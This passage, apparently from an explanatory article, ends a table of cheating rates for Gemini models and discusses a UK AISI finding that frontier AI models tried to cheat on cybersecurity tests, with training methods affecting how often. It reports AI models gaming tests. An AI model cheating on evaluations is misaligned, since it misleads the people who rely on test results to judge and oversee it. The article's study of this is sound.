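| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates, out of 20, are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models also differ in size, data and much else, so we can't tell from these figures which training method produced the differences. UK AISI concluded from its own cybersecurity tests that training techniques substantially affect cheating and that capability alone doesn't explain it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. To find out whether a particular step penalty reduces cheating, a developer would have to train the same starting model with and without it and give both versions the same private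 test.
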